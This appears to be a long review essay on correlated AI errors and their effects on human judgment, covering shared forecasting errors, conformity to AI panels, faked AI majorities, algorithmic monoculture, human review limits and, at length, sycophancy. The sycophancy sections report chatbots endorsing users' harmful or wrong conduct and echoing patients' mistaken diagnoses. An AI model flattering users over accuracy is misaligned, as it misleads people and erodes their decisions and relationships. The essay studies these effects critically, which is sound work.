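Asking AI models about both a claim and its opposite exposes some of the errors they share. If two models each accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, both have made a mistake, and a person can see this without knowing which number is larger. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right, so the check misses the error.

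### Forecasts that share an outcome

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts their correlation with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

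This way of measuring errors makes forecasters look more alike than they are. If two people both give a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin, both have an error of −0.5 when it lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither has copied the other and neither could have made a better forecast.

We can estimate how much of the 0.77 comes from shared luck. Let *u* be the part of the squared error that comes from the unpredictability of the outcomes, and *v* the part that comes from each forecaster's own mistakes. If those mistakes are unrelated, the correlation is still about

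*u* / (*u* + *v*)

The Metaculus crowd's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, which can serve as a rough value for *u*. The three models averaged 0.175, so shared outcomes alone could produce a correlation of about 0.5. For the total correlation to reach 0.77, the models' own mistakes would need a correlation of about 0.55. These estimates are rough because the crowd also made mistakes and may have had information that the models lacked.

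The models seem to share errors, but the comparison with people is unfair. Two human forecasters who made unrelated mistakes and each had a mean squared error of 0.12 would have a correlation of 0.7 on these questions. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from research published in 2014, years before anyone asked these questions. A fair test would calculate the correlation between individual Metaculus forecasters on the same 568 questions.

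Spiro estimates that the three models are worth about as much as 1.3 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is the limit however many such models are added. Without the shared luck, three models would be worth about 1.4, which hardly changes the practical conclusion. All three models also overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove an error they share.

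These models are old, and their successors forecast much better. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more, as Kim and colleagues found. The figures of 0.77 and 0.55 may therefore not hold for the models people use today.

### Going along with the group

Agreement also influences people in ways that have little to do with evidence. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch placed one participant in a group of seven to nine actors for what looked like a simple eyesight test. On some trials, the actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with them on about 32% of these trials, though other accounts put the figure at 37%. When one other person disagreed with the group, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

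Psychologists distinguish between conforming because others may know better and conforming to avoid standing out. A group of machines gives people less reason to fear disapproval. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports mixed results from experiments that replaced Asch's actors with robots. One found no significant conformity, another found that people conformed, and a third found that children conformed while adults tended to resist.

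### How people use a panel of AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers on tasks with right answers. The 348 participants, recruited in Japan, each judged 50 cases in one of three tasks. They predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to see a partner again. Participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 64% of the time, and each adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases.

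Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. On the income task, they scored 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64%. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one adviser on any task.

Participants responded strongly to how much the advisers agreed. The table shows how often participants with five advisers switched to the majority's answer when it differed from their own.

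| Task | All five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. Participants became more confident after unanimous advice. When the panel split three to two, participants' confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks, and the advice did not improve their accuracy on any task.

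Participants often followed unanimous advice even when it was wrong. On the income task with panels of three, those who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all the advisers opposed them, compared with 60% when the panel was split. Unanimity also made participants more likely to accept good advice. When they were wrong and the majority was right, they switched 90% of the time after a unanimous answer and 46% after a split one.

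Tsuchiya and Baba describe this as overreliance on consensus, and see a dissenter as a useful check. But a dissenter can also lead people to reject good advice. Suppose someone who is right 64% of the time disagrees with the majority of five advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If everyone's errors are independent, the majority has a 97% chance of being right if it is unanimous, 88% if it is four to one, and 57% if it is three to two. A four-to-one majority is therefore still well worth following. Yet on the reoffending task, one dissenter cut participants' acceptance of correct advice from 68% to 35%, and did not measurably improve their resistance to wrong advice.

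The same calculation could explain the three-to-two result. Two of the three advisers in the majority cancel out the two in the minority, so the panel is worth no more than one adviser, and even someone who used the advice perfectly would have gained little from it. Tsuchiya and Baba think the disagreement confused participants, which may also be true.

These advisers were also decision trees rather than chatbots. Decision trees are simple statistical models that sort cases using a series of questions. The researchers chose trees that were equally accurate but made different predictions from case to case, and used GPT-4o to write explanations of their predictions. Agreement among advisers selected to differ is better evidence than agreement among chatbots trained on much the same text, so participants had good reason to be impressed by it. The experiment shows that people respond to agreement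 among AI advisers, but it does not test whether they respond less when the advisers are redundant. A study of correlation neglect would need to vary that redundancy.

### Three agents running on one model

*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) came closer to testing redundant advice. In the study, 127 people discussed questions in a group chat with three AI agents, all running on GPT-4o. In one condition, all three agents argued against the participant. In another, one opposed the participant and two agreed. In a third, the agents began with that same split, but the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

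On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three AI agents opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. Opposition from only one agent had the smallest effect. When the agents gradually came to agree with one another, people's confidence rose later but ended up higher than when only one agent opposed them. The differences between these conditions were smaller on questions of value.

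Lee and Lee conclude that the pattern of agreement influences people regardless of what the agents say. Their experiment can't quite show that, because people facing three opponents also read more opposing arguments than people facing one. Researchers could separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more arguments by giving everyone the same arguments and varying only how many agents deliver them. The experiment also had no condition with one agent alone or with human opponents, so it is unclear how much the extra agents added or whether a human group would have had the same effect.

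When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected that they were coordinating, and some became more attached to their original view. Repetition is a useful sign that several voices have one source. But a developer could make the agents sound different without making their errors any less similar.

### AI agents inside human groups

Agreement can also develop over time as people copy one another. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired members described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a similarity score. The share of AI agents in a group ranged from none to 75%.

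When agents made up 12.5% of a group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group. They were 23% less alike with 33% agents and 15% less alike with 50%. With 75% agents, the descriptions were again slightly more alike than in the all-human group, but this time people had moved towards the agents' language. Groups led by humans described the shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while the group dominated by agents listed triangles and squares.

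The agents ran on the same model, so their descriptions were very similar before the game began. They changed their wording less than people did. People who adjusted to each partner therefore kept meeting nearly the same description, which came to seem like the group's normal way of speaking. When the researchers used a weaker model, which described the shape less consistently, a group with 33% agents reached almost as much agreement as the one with 12.5%.

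People said they were less willing to adopt a description when they thought their partner was an AI. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 75% agents, although people there agreed less with the final description. Chen and colleagues regard the reluctance as protective. But after the game, participants looked at the descriptions while guessing who was an AI, so some may have assumed that descriptions they already disliked came from an AI.

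Following the majority wasn't a mistake in this game, because players aimed to match each other and there was no correct description. The study shows how a common starting point can give agents influence over a group, but not that agents make the group's beliefs less accurate. The percentages are also uncertain, because the group with 75% agents contained six people and each condition seems to have had only one group. Some of the differences may reflect who happened to be in each group.

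### Faked majorities

Someone who controls many AI accounts can fake widespread agreement, which used to take many people or a lot of writing. Suppose 40 people comment on a plan for a new road, with 30 opposed and 10 in favour. If a supporter adds 50 AI accounts that each write a favourable comment in a different style, 60 of the 90 comments support the plan. A reader who counts the comments will misjudge what people think, and may change their own mind.

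Several researchers have warned that AI agents could be used to fake a consensus. Tsuchiya and Baba call this an "artificial majority", and Lee and Lee call it "consensus theater". Chen and colleagues cite work by Schroeder and others on swarms of AI agents that could imitate grassroots support. The experiments partly support these warnings. In Lee and Lee's study, the researchers set up the agents to oppose people, and people still moved towards the agents' views. But none of the three studies measured a real campaign. Outside the laboratory, readers also see messages from people they know, and they may ignore comments from strangers on a subject they already care about.

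Fake majorities, like other attempts at mass persuasion, are likely to have more influence when readers have no opinion and few other sources, as when they read reviews of an unfamiliar product.

### When everyone asks the same few models

The errors of a few models could also spread through a whole population without anyone intending it. Spiro looked for signs of this among human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The study compared the crowd's forecast before that month with its forecast from February 2023 or soon after. The crowd had moved towards the forecasts of the three AI models, but it had also moved towards the truth. After adjustment for the movement towards the truth, the remaining movement towards the models was not statistically significant (β = 0.023, *p* = 0.36).

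That estimate means that if the models' forecast was 30 points above the crowd's, the crowd moved 0.7 points towards it. The data are compatible with anything from a slight movement away to a movement of about 2 points towards the models' forecast. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise that chance to 80%, but the paper's own margin of error implies that it would take around 1,300.

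The timing makes the result even less informative. Few forecasters could have been relying on ChatGPT by early 2023, and the three models in the study came out later. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the crowd's forecast is a median, which barely moves if a minority copies an AI. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in 2023 and almost no evidence about ordinary users today.

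A simple calculation shows what could happen if many people did rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 people are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority vote is almost always right. If they all consult one AI that is right 85% of the time, and each follows it on a random 80% of questions, their individual accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but their majority vote is now right only 85% of the time. When the AI is wrong, each person has just a 12% chance of being right, so the majority is wrong too. The majority will be wrong whenever the AI is wrong if people rely on it for more than one question in six.

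If the same people divided themselves equally among five AI models with independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. If the five models always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right 85% of the time, as with one model. Real crowds are less accurate than this imaginary one because people's errors overlap too. A crowd that was right only 75% of the time by itself would be more accurate if it consulted even a single AI.

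The loss of independence matters most where institutions depend on combining separate judgments, as juries, prediction markets and elections do. When people act alone, shared errors make the harm happen all at once, though they don't lower average accuracy. If 1,000 drivers each independently choose a wrong road 15% of the time, about 150 of them get lost each day, on many different roads. If they all follow one navigation system that is wrong on 15% of days, nobody gets lost on most days, but on the others all 1,000 end up on the same wrong road.

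Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers depend on the same system. Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, using real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews when each firm picked a model at random. That share would be 0.3% if the rankings were unrelated, and 75% if all the firms used one model to fill the same job.

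Some of that exclusion may be deserved, because firms that judge applicants well will tend to reject the same unsuitable ones. Unrelated rankings would be fairer only in the way that a lottery is fair. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, since about as many people get hired and those with several offers have more choice. But if a shared model wrongly ranks an applicant low, applying elsewhere no longer helps.

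Individual users and firms have little reason to prevent this. Someone who switches from a less popular model to the most accurate one gets better advice and only slightly reduces the variety of errors in the population. If everyone switches, each person may be better informed while their combined judgment gets worse.

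## Advice that agrees with the user

A chatbot's answer depends partly on what the user seems to believe, so two people who ask the same model about the same matter may get different advice. If two sisters quarrel and each describes it to a chatbot, each may be told that she behaved reasonably. People tend to treat agreement from someone outside a dispute as a sign that they are right, but it is weak evidence when the outsider agrees with nearly everyone.

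### One-sided search and one-sided weighing

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. For example, someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them looks up its dangers and finds plenty. They then accept a study that supports their suspicion and look for flaws in one that doesn't.

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and tested 8-10-12, which fitted. The rule was "increasing numbers", so tests like this seemed to confirm a guess that was too narrow, whereas testing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake.

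Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that searching this way is often sensible. Someone with one dead bulb in a string of 100 should test the bulb they suspect, not the other 99. The method misleads people when their guess covers only part of the truth, as in Wason's task. It also misleads people online, who may search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" and not realise that their wording has slanted the results.

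Other people usually limit the harm that one-sided reasoning can do. According to the argumentative theory of reasoning, people reason mainly to make and judge arguments with others, so one person's biased case is normally answered by someone else's. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review of research on bias in conversations with AI, argues that a chatbot that validates its users removes this check. Even friends chosen because they agree may push back, since they may have met the other person in a quarrel or be tired of hearing about it.

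### How training on approval rewards agreement

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, this training produces sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

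Even a slight preference for agreement could have a large effect. Suppose raters compare an agreeable answer with an equally good critical one and choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. A model that always agrees wins 55% of these comparisons, while one that agrees 55% of the time, to match the raters' preference, wins only 50.5%. Training that rewarded only winning would push the model towards agreeing every time. Real training also rewards other qualities, including accuracy, so models do not agree with everything.

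Approval may not be the only reason models agree with users. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may also treat a request for help as a request to verify the user's idea, or produce whatever is most consistent with the conversation so far. Their experiment does not separate these explanations.

### When a question comes back as evidence

How much should agreement count? Suppose someone is 60% sure that a business plan is good. An independent adviser approves 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while a sycophantic one approves 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. (These figures are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the person should end up this sure:

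| | Independent adviser | Sycophantic adviser |
|---|---|---|
| After approval | 86% | 64% |
| After disapproval | 27% | 27% |

A person who mistakes the sycophantic adviser for an independent one will be 86% sure that a plan it approves is good, when they should be 64% sure. Disapproval is equally informative from both advisers, but the sycophantic one disapproves of only a fifth of bad plans.

Batista and Griffiths analyse a purer case, in which an AI chooses examples to fit the user's guess. Such examples would look the same whether or not the guess was true, so they are not evidence for it. A user who mistakes them for a fair sample becomes more confident with each one. If users state guesses in proportion to how likely they think each guess is, their beliefs on average move no closer to the truth. This happens even if they weigh evidence perfectly, as long as they don't know how the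 AI chose the examples.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of Wason's game with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was "all even numbers", and the chatbot supplied new triples after receiving each participant's guess. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
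| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. But the ordinary chatbot may not have been responding to those guesses, since 8-10-12 is an obvious triple to offer after 2-4-6. Dropout also differed between groups. About 16% of the random-number group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

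The difference between the groups that saw contradicting and confirming triples was not statistically significant, whereas random triples helped far more people find the rule. Examples that did not depend on what the participant already thought seem to have helped most.

Knowing about sycophancy should help, because a user can then discount the agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated ideal reasoners in repeated conversations with a chatbot. Those who knew it might be sycophantic became certain of something false much less often than those who did not, but still more often than similar users of a chatbot that made things up without regard to their views.

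### Asking who was in the wrong

The best-known experiments on sycophantic advice concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 language models with people and found that, on average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often. In an example reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors there should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the visitor's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

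Two of the headline comparisons need careful reading. The researchers selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they behaved badly, choosing only posts that the community had condemned. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, while the community's figure was zero because of how the posts were selected. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, but that percentage counts only replies that explicitly took a side, typically about 1,430 out of 6,560, so the models explicitly endorsed roughly one act in ten. Some of the remaining replies may still have sounded approving, since people often read "neutral" replies as support when Cheng and colleagues tried them out.

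They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical chatbot.

After the live conversations, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than users of the critical one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. For imagined disputes, these differences grew to 1.5 to 2 points and 1 to 1.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those given sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those given critical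 advice. People still rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were about 13% more likely to return for similar advice. Many called the sycophantic model "fair" or "objective".

Making the reply warmer did not change its effect on people's judgments. Telling them that a person had written it did not change the effect either, although they trusted the supposed human more. These results come close to showing that people rely equally on an outsider's agreement whether it comes from a person or an AI, even though AI systems seem to give it more freely.

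It is less clear that sycophantic advice made people's judgments worse than no advice would have. Every group received advice, so the critical replies may have caused part of the difference by making people feel guilty. In the live study, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right not to apologise, for example if their partner was bullying them.

### Comparing sycophantic advice with no advice

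Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made the missing comparison for a different kind of decision. About 1,500 people each completed ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a chatbot with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

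The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. The gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations were supportive, and the gap was about the same as without a chat.

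Convergence is not always an improvement, since people who consult the same adviser may share its mistakes. But on questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments they hear. As support, they found more convergence among people who used AI at least weekly, though these people may differ in other ways.

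The evidence from politics is mixed. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in that research. The harm may therefore depend on a model being more sycophantic than people are used to.

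Current models are still sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and others available in September 2026. Each message described one of the 30 tasks and stated a leaning in one direction or the other. On average, every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. The study covered only first replies about economic decisions, so it didn't test how models respond to an angry user or a long argument.

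The two groups disagree about whether companies have a reason to make models still more agreeable. Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and enjoyable. But Cheng compared endorsement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some agreement with even more. Both results make sense if people like a moderate amount of agreement, in which case companies have little reason to increase or reduce sycophancy.

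### Patients who have already chosen a diagnosis

People also influence a model through the facts they emphasise. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had one language model play a patient and others play the doctor, using 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a medical exam. In the biased version, the patient believed a wrong answer and stressed the symptoms that fitted it, without hiding the others. After three rounds of conversation, the doctor chose one of four answers.

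| Model acting as doctor | Unbiased patient | Biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

With the biased patient, 81% of GPT-3.5's errors matched the patient's belief, so it gave the patient's mistaken diagnosis in about 61% of all cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in about 16% of cases. Zuo and colleagues compare the share of matching errors with the one-third expected from random mistakes. That comparison exaggerates the patient's influence because they chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's belief, and a model might have given that answer anyway.

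Some of the harm happened during the questioning. When o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, interviewed the patients itself, the patient's bias lowered its diagnostic accuracy by only two percentage points. When it made the final diagnosis from interviews by the other models, the drop was 6 to 15 points. The other models may have asked less useful questions, or put the patient's theory into the record as if it were their own, so that a patient reading the conversation would see the doctor repeating their belief.

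Instructing the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to watch for the patient's bias helped some models and harmed others. The models are old. Zuo and colleagues call the simulation a stress test, since few real patients push one diagnosis so consistently, and they did not test human doctors, who might be misled by the same story.

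### How a small bias can grow

An AI can also learn a bias from many people and pass it on to others. Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second. Half of the sets were sad on average and half happy, but the participants called 53% of the sets sad. A neural network trained on their answers called 65% of new sets sad.

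The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they used random answers, 53% of them "sad", it answered "sad" every time. When there is no pattern to learn, the best guess is always the more common answer, just as always agreeing is the best way to please raters who slightly prefer agreement.

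A new group of participants then judged sets of faces, saw the network's answers and could change their own. Before they began working with the network, they called 50% of sets sad. In the last block of trials with it, they called 61% sad in their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the network's. People who saw other people's judgments instead of the network's did not show this increase.

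The AI label contributed to the effect. People changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed with them, but only 17% of the time when they believed the same network was a person. They also changed it 32% of the time when they disagreed with a person they believed was an AI.

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the newly biased answers, so their experiment cannot show whether the bias would keep growing over repeated rounds. People's original bias had also mostly faded with practice, which might slow any further growth.

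The same kind of learning can improve judgment. In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted their estimates by about two points, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large by the researchers' measures, so the bias spread partly unnoticed.

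### Keeping the bias after the AI has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people can keep repeating an AI's mistakes after it stops advising them. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong when the split was 40 to 60.

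In one experiment, people misclassified 37% of those images with the AI's advice and 33% after the advice stopped. Another group misclassified 7% before using the AI and 37% once it began advising them, so their earlier practice did not protect them. Around 81% of participants said they had noticed errors in the advice. People who had used the AI also showed its bias on images with equal numbers of each colour, on which it had never advised them.

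In a similar experiment, the error rate fell from 35% to 18% when the AI was removed, but it stayed above the 5% error rate of people who had never used one. These tests took place immediately after the AI's advice, so they can't show whether the bias lasts for days or months. Glickman and Sharot's work on different tasks supports the main finding. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later study by the same research group on whether warnings help, also cites a case in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions. Such a lasting influence is harmful only if the predictions are worse than the clinicians' own judgment.

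### When AI corrects a false belief

Conversations with AI can also weaken people's existing beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that such conversations reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this as evidence that people can engineer AI to persuade. A chatbot instructed to argue against a belief can make up for a user's one-sided search by supplying evidence the user never looked for.

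Conlon and Schwardmann used the same two models for their ordinary and more sycophantic chatbots. Adding an instruction to be more sycophantic was enough to remove most of the convergence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary experiments in which networks of people and AI systems ended up less polarised.

Setting a chatbot to disagree does not make it a good adviser. If it argues against every plan, its disapproval is no more informative than a flatterer's praise, and only the facts it provides can help. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts. A chatbot told to persuade can also argue for something false, as the one that promoted the worse index fund did.

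A chatbot's ability to check what a user says also depends on the subject. It can check a tax calculation or cite public evidence about a conspiracy theory, but what it knows about a family quarrel may come entirely from one of the people involved. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Even a critical chatbot would have to guess at the other person's side of the story unless that person had a chance to tell it.

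## Checking more AI output than people can attend to

People who distrust fluent, flattering or unanimous answers can check them, but checking takes time and people don't always notice an error that is in front of them. When there is too much output to check, a common shortcut is to look closely only when there is a visible sign of trouble, such as a failed test. The validity of this cue depends on how many errors produce such a sign.

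### Why people miss errors when they monitor

People's attention declines the longer they monitor something. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour, as wartime radar operators had missed more signals late in a shift.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

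Some of those extra misses may be reasonable. If a false alarm and a missed error do equal harm, a reviewer should flag an output only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. When half of all outputs are wrong, any evidence that favours an error is enough. When only one in 100 is wrong, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. The same reluctance to flag is a mistake when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a weapon in a suitcase.

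People also put in less effort as a system proves reliable. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine for faults, which people do badly. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." People who check less also find fewer of the errors that would justify checking more, as happens with the aids that professionals use.

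### How a better system can leave more errors

These limits matter more when a system produces a lot of output. Suppose a company replaces an AI system with one that makes a tenth as many errors per output, and uses it to produce ten times as much. Suppose also that reviewers miss twice as large a share of the errors, because errors are now rarer. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Old system | New system |
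|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors before review | 50 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 30% | 60% |
| Errors left after review | 15 | 30 |
| Errors left per 1,000 outputs | 15 | 3 |

The new system leaves twice as many errors in total, although each output is only one-fifth as likely to contain one. Whether this is worse depends on what the outputs are for. A company that answers 10,000 letters with 30 mistakes probably serves its customers better than one that answers 1,000 with 15. But if each error is a security hole in the same software, 30 are worse than 15.

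The reviewers' work also becomes more tedious. At one minute per output, they need about 17 hours to review the old system's work and 167 hours for the new system's. They find an error about every half-hour with the old system and one every eight hours with the new one. If they have time to review only 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, chosen at random, their sample will contain about five errors, and they will catch two. With perfect attention they would catch all five, but 45 would remain in the outputs they didn't review, so a way to select the riskiest outputs would help more than reviewing more carefully.

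This result assumes that the share of errors missed doubles. If it stayed at 30%, both systems would leave 15 errors. A doubling is plausible because the share of targets missed in Wolfe's data nearly doubled when targets became ten times rarer, but searching an image is a different task from checking a legal argument.

### When help makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

A company could give its reviewers an AI assistant. Ideally this would produce complementarity, in which a person and an AI together judge better than either alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of assistance with 416 people, who made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether a chatbot had lied, whether a plan for a robot was dangerous and whether statements about different cultures were true. The researchers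 chose tasks because AI models often failed on them, so errors were common, and the results reflect how well people judge answers more than how long they can stay alert.

Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Without help, the human answer was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The human answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

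In one form of assistance, Sonnet suggested up to three possible answers, each with a short justification. People saw the suggestions in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred. With this help, people's accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the questions that Sonnet got right, it rose by 7.3 percentage points. The accuracy formula, *a*·*q*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*q*₀, shows how these changes nearly cancelled out:

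| | Accuracy when Sonnet was right (*q*₁) | Accuracy when Sonnet was wrong (*q*₀) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| With suggestions | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and wrong on 34.7%, so the change in the total was

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 percentage points

The suggestions left the totals almost unchanged, but they made people less useful as a check on Sonnet. The share of questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so even a perfect choice between the two would score about 72% instead of 78%.

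The other form of assistance used Google's Gemini, which divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the cultural questions, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its work. People recognised 89.7% of the dangerous robot plans without help, but 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's answers.

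Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not prove causation. They collected the data for each condition separately, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so people who received help may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

The figures also group questions by whether the model was right when it worked alone, not by whether the advice people saw was right. This matters most for a set of 300 factual questions, where the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping people. Accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions, perhaps because people who would otherwise have looked up the answer relied on a model that couldn't. Without those 300 questions, total accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points. The suggestions also raised accuracy by over 30 points on one small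 dataset about fairness, so this kind of help can be useful.

People often chose a wrong answer even when the correct one was on the screen. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time in the dataset on lying and 16% of the time in a dataset about which reply people prefer. Choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time, since there were never more than three suggestions. People did not see Sonnet's ranking, so they could not have been deferring to it. Perhaps the justification for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or the questions that misled Sonnet also tended to mislead people.

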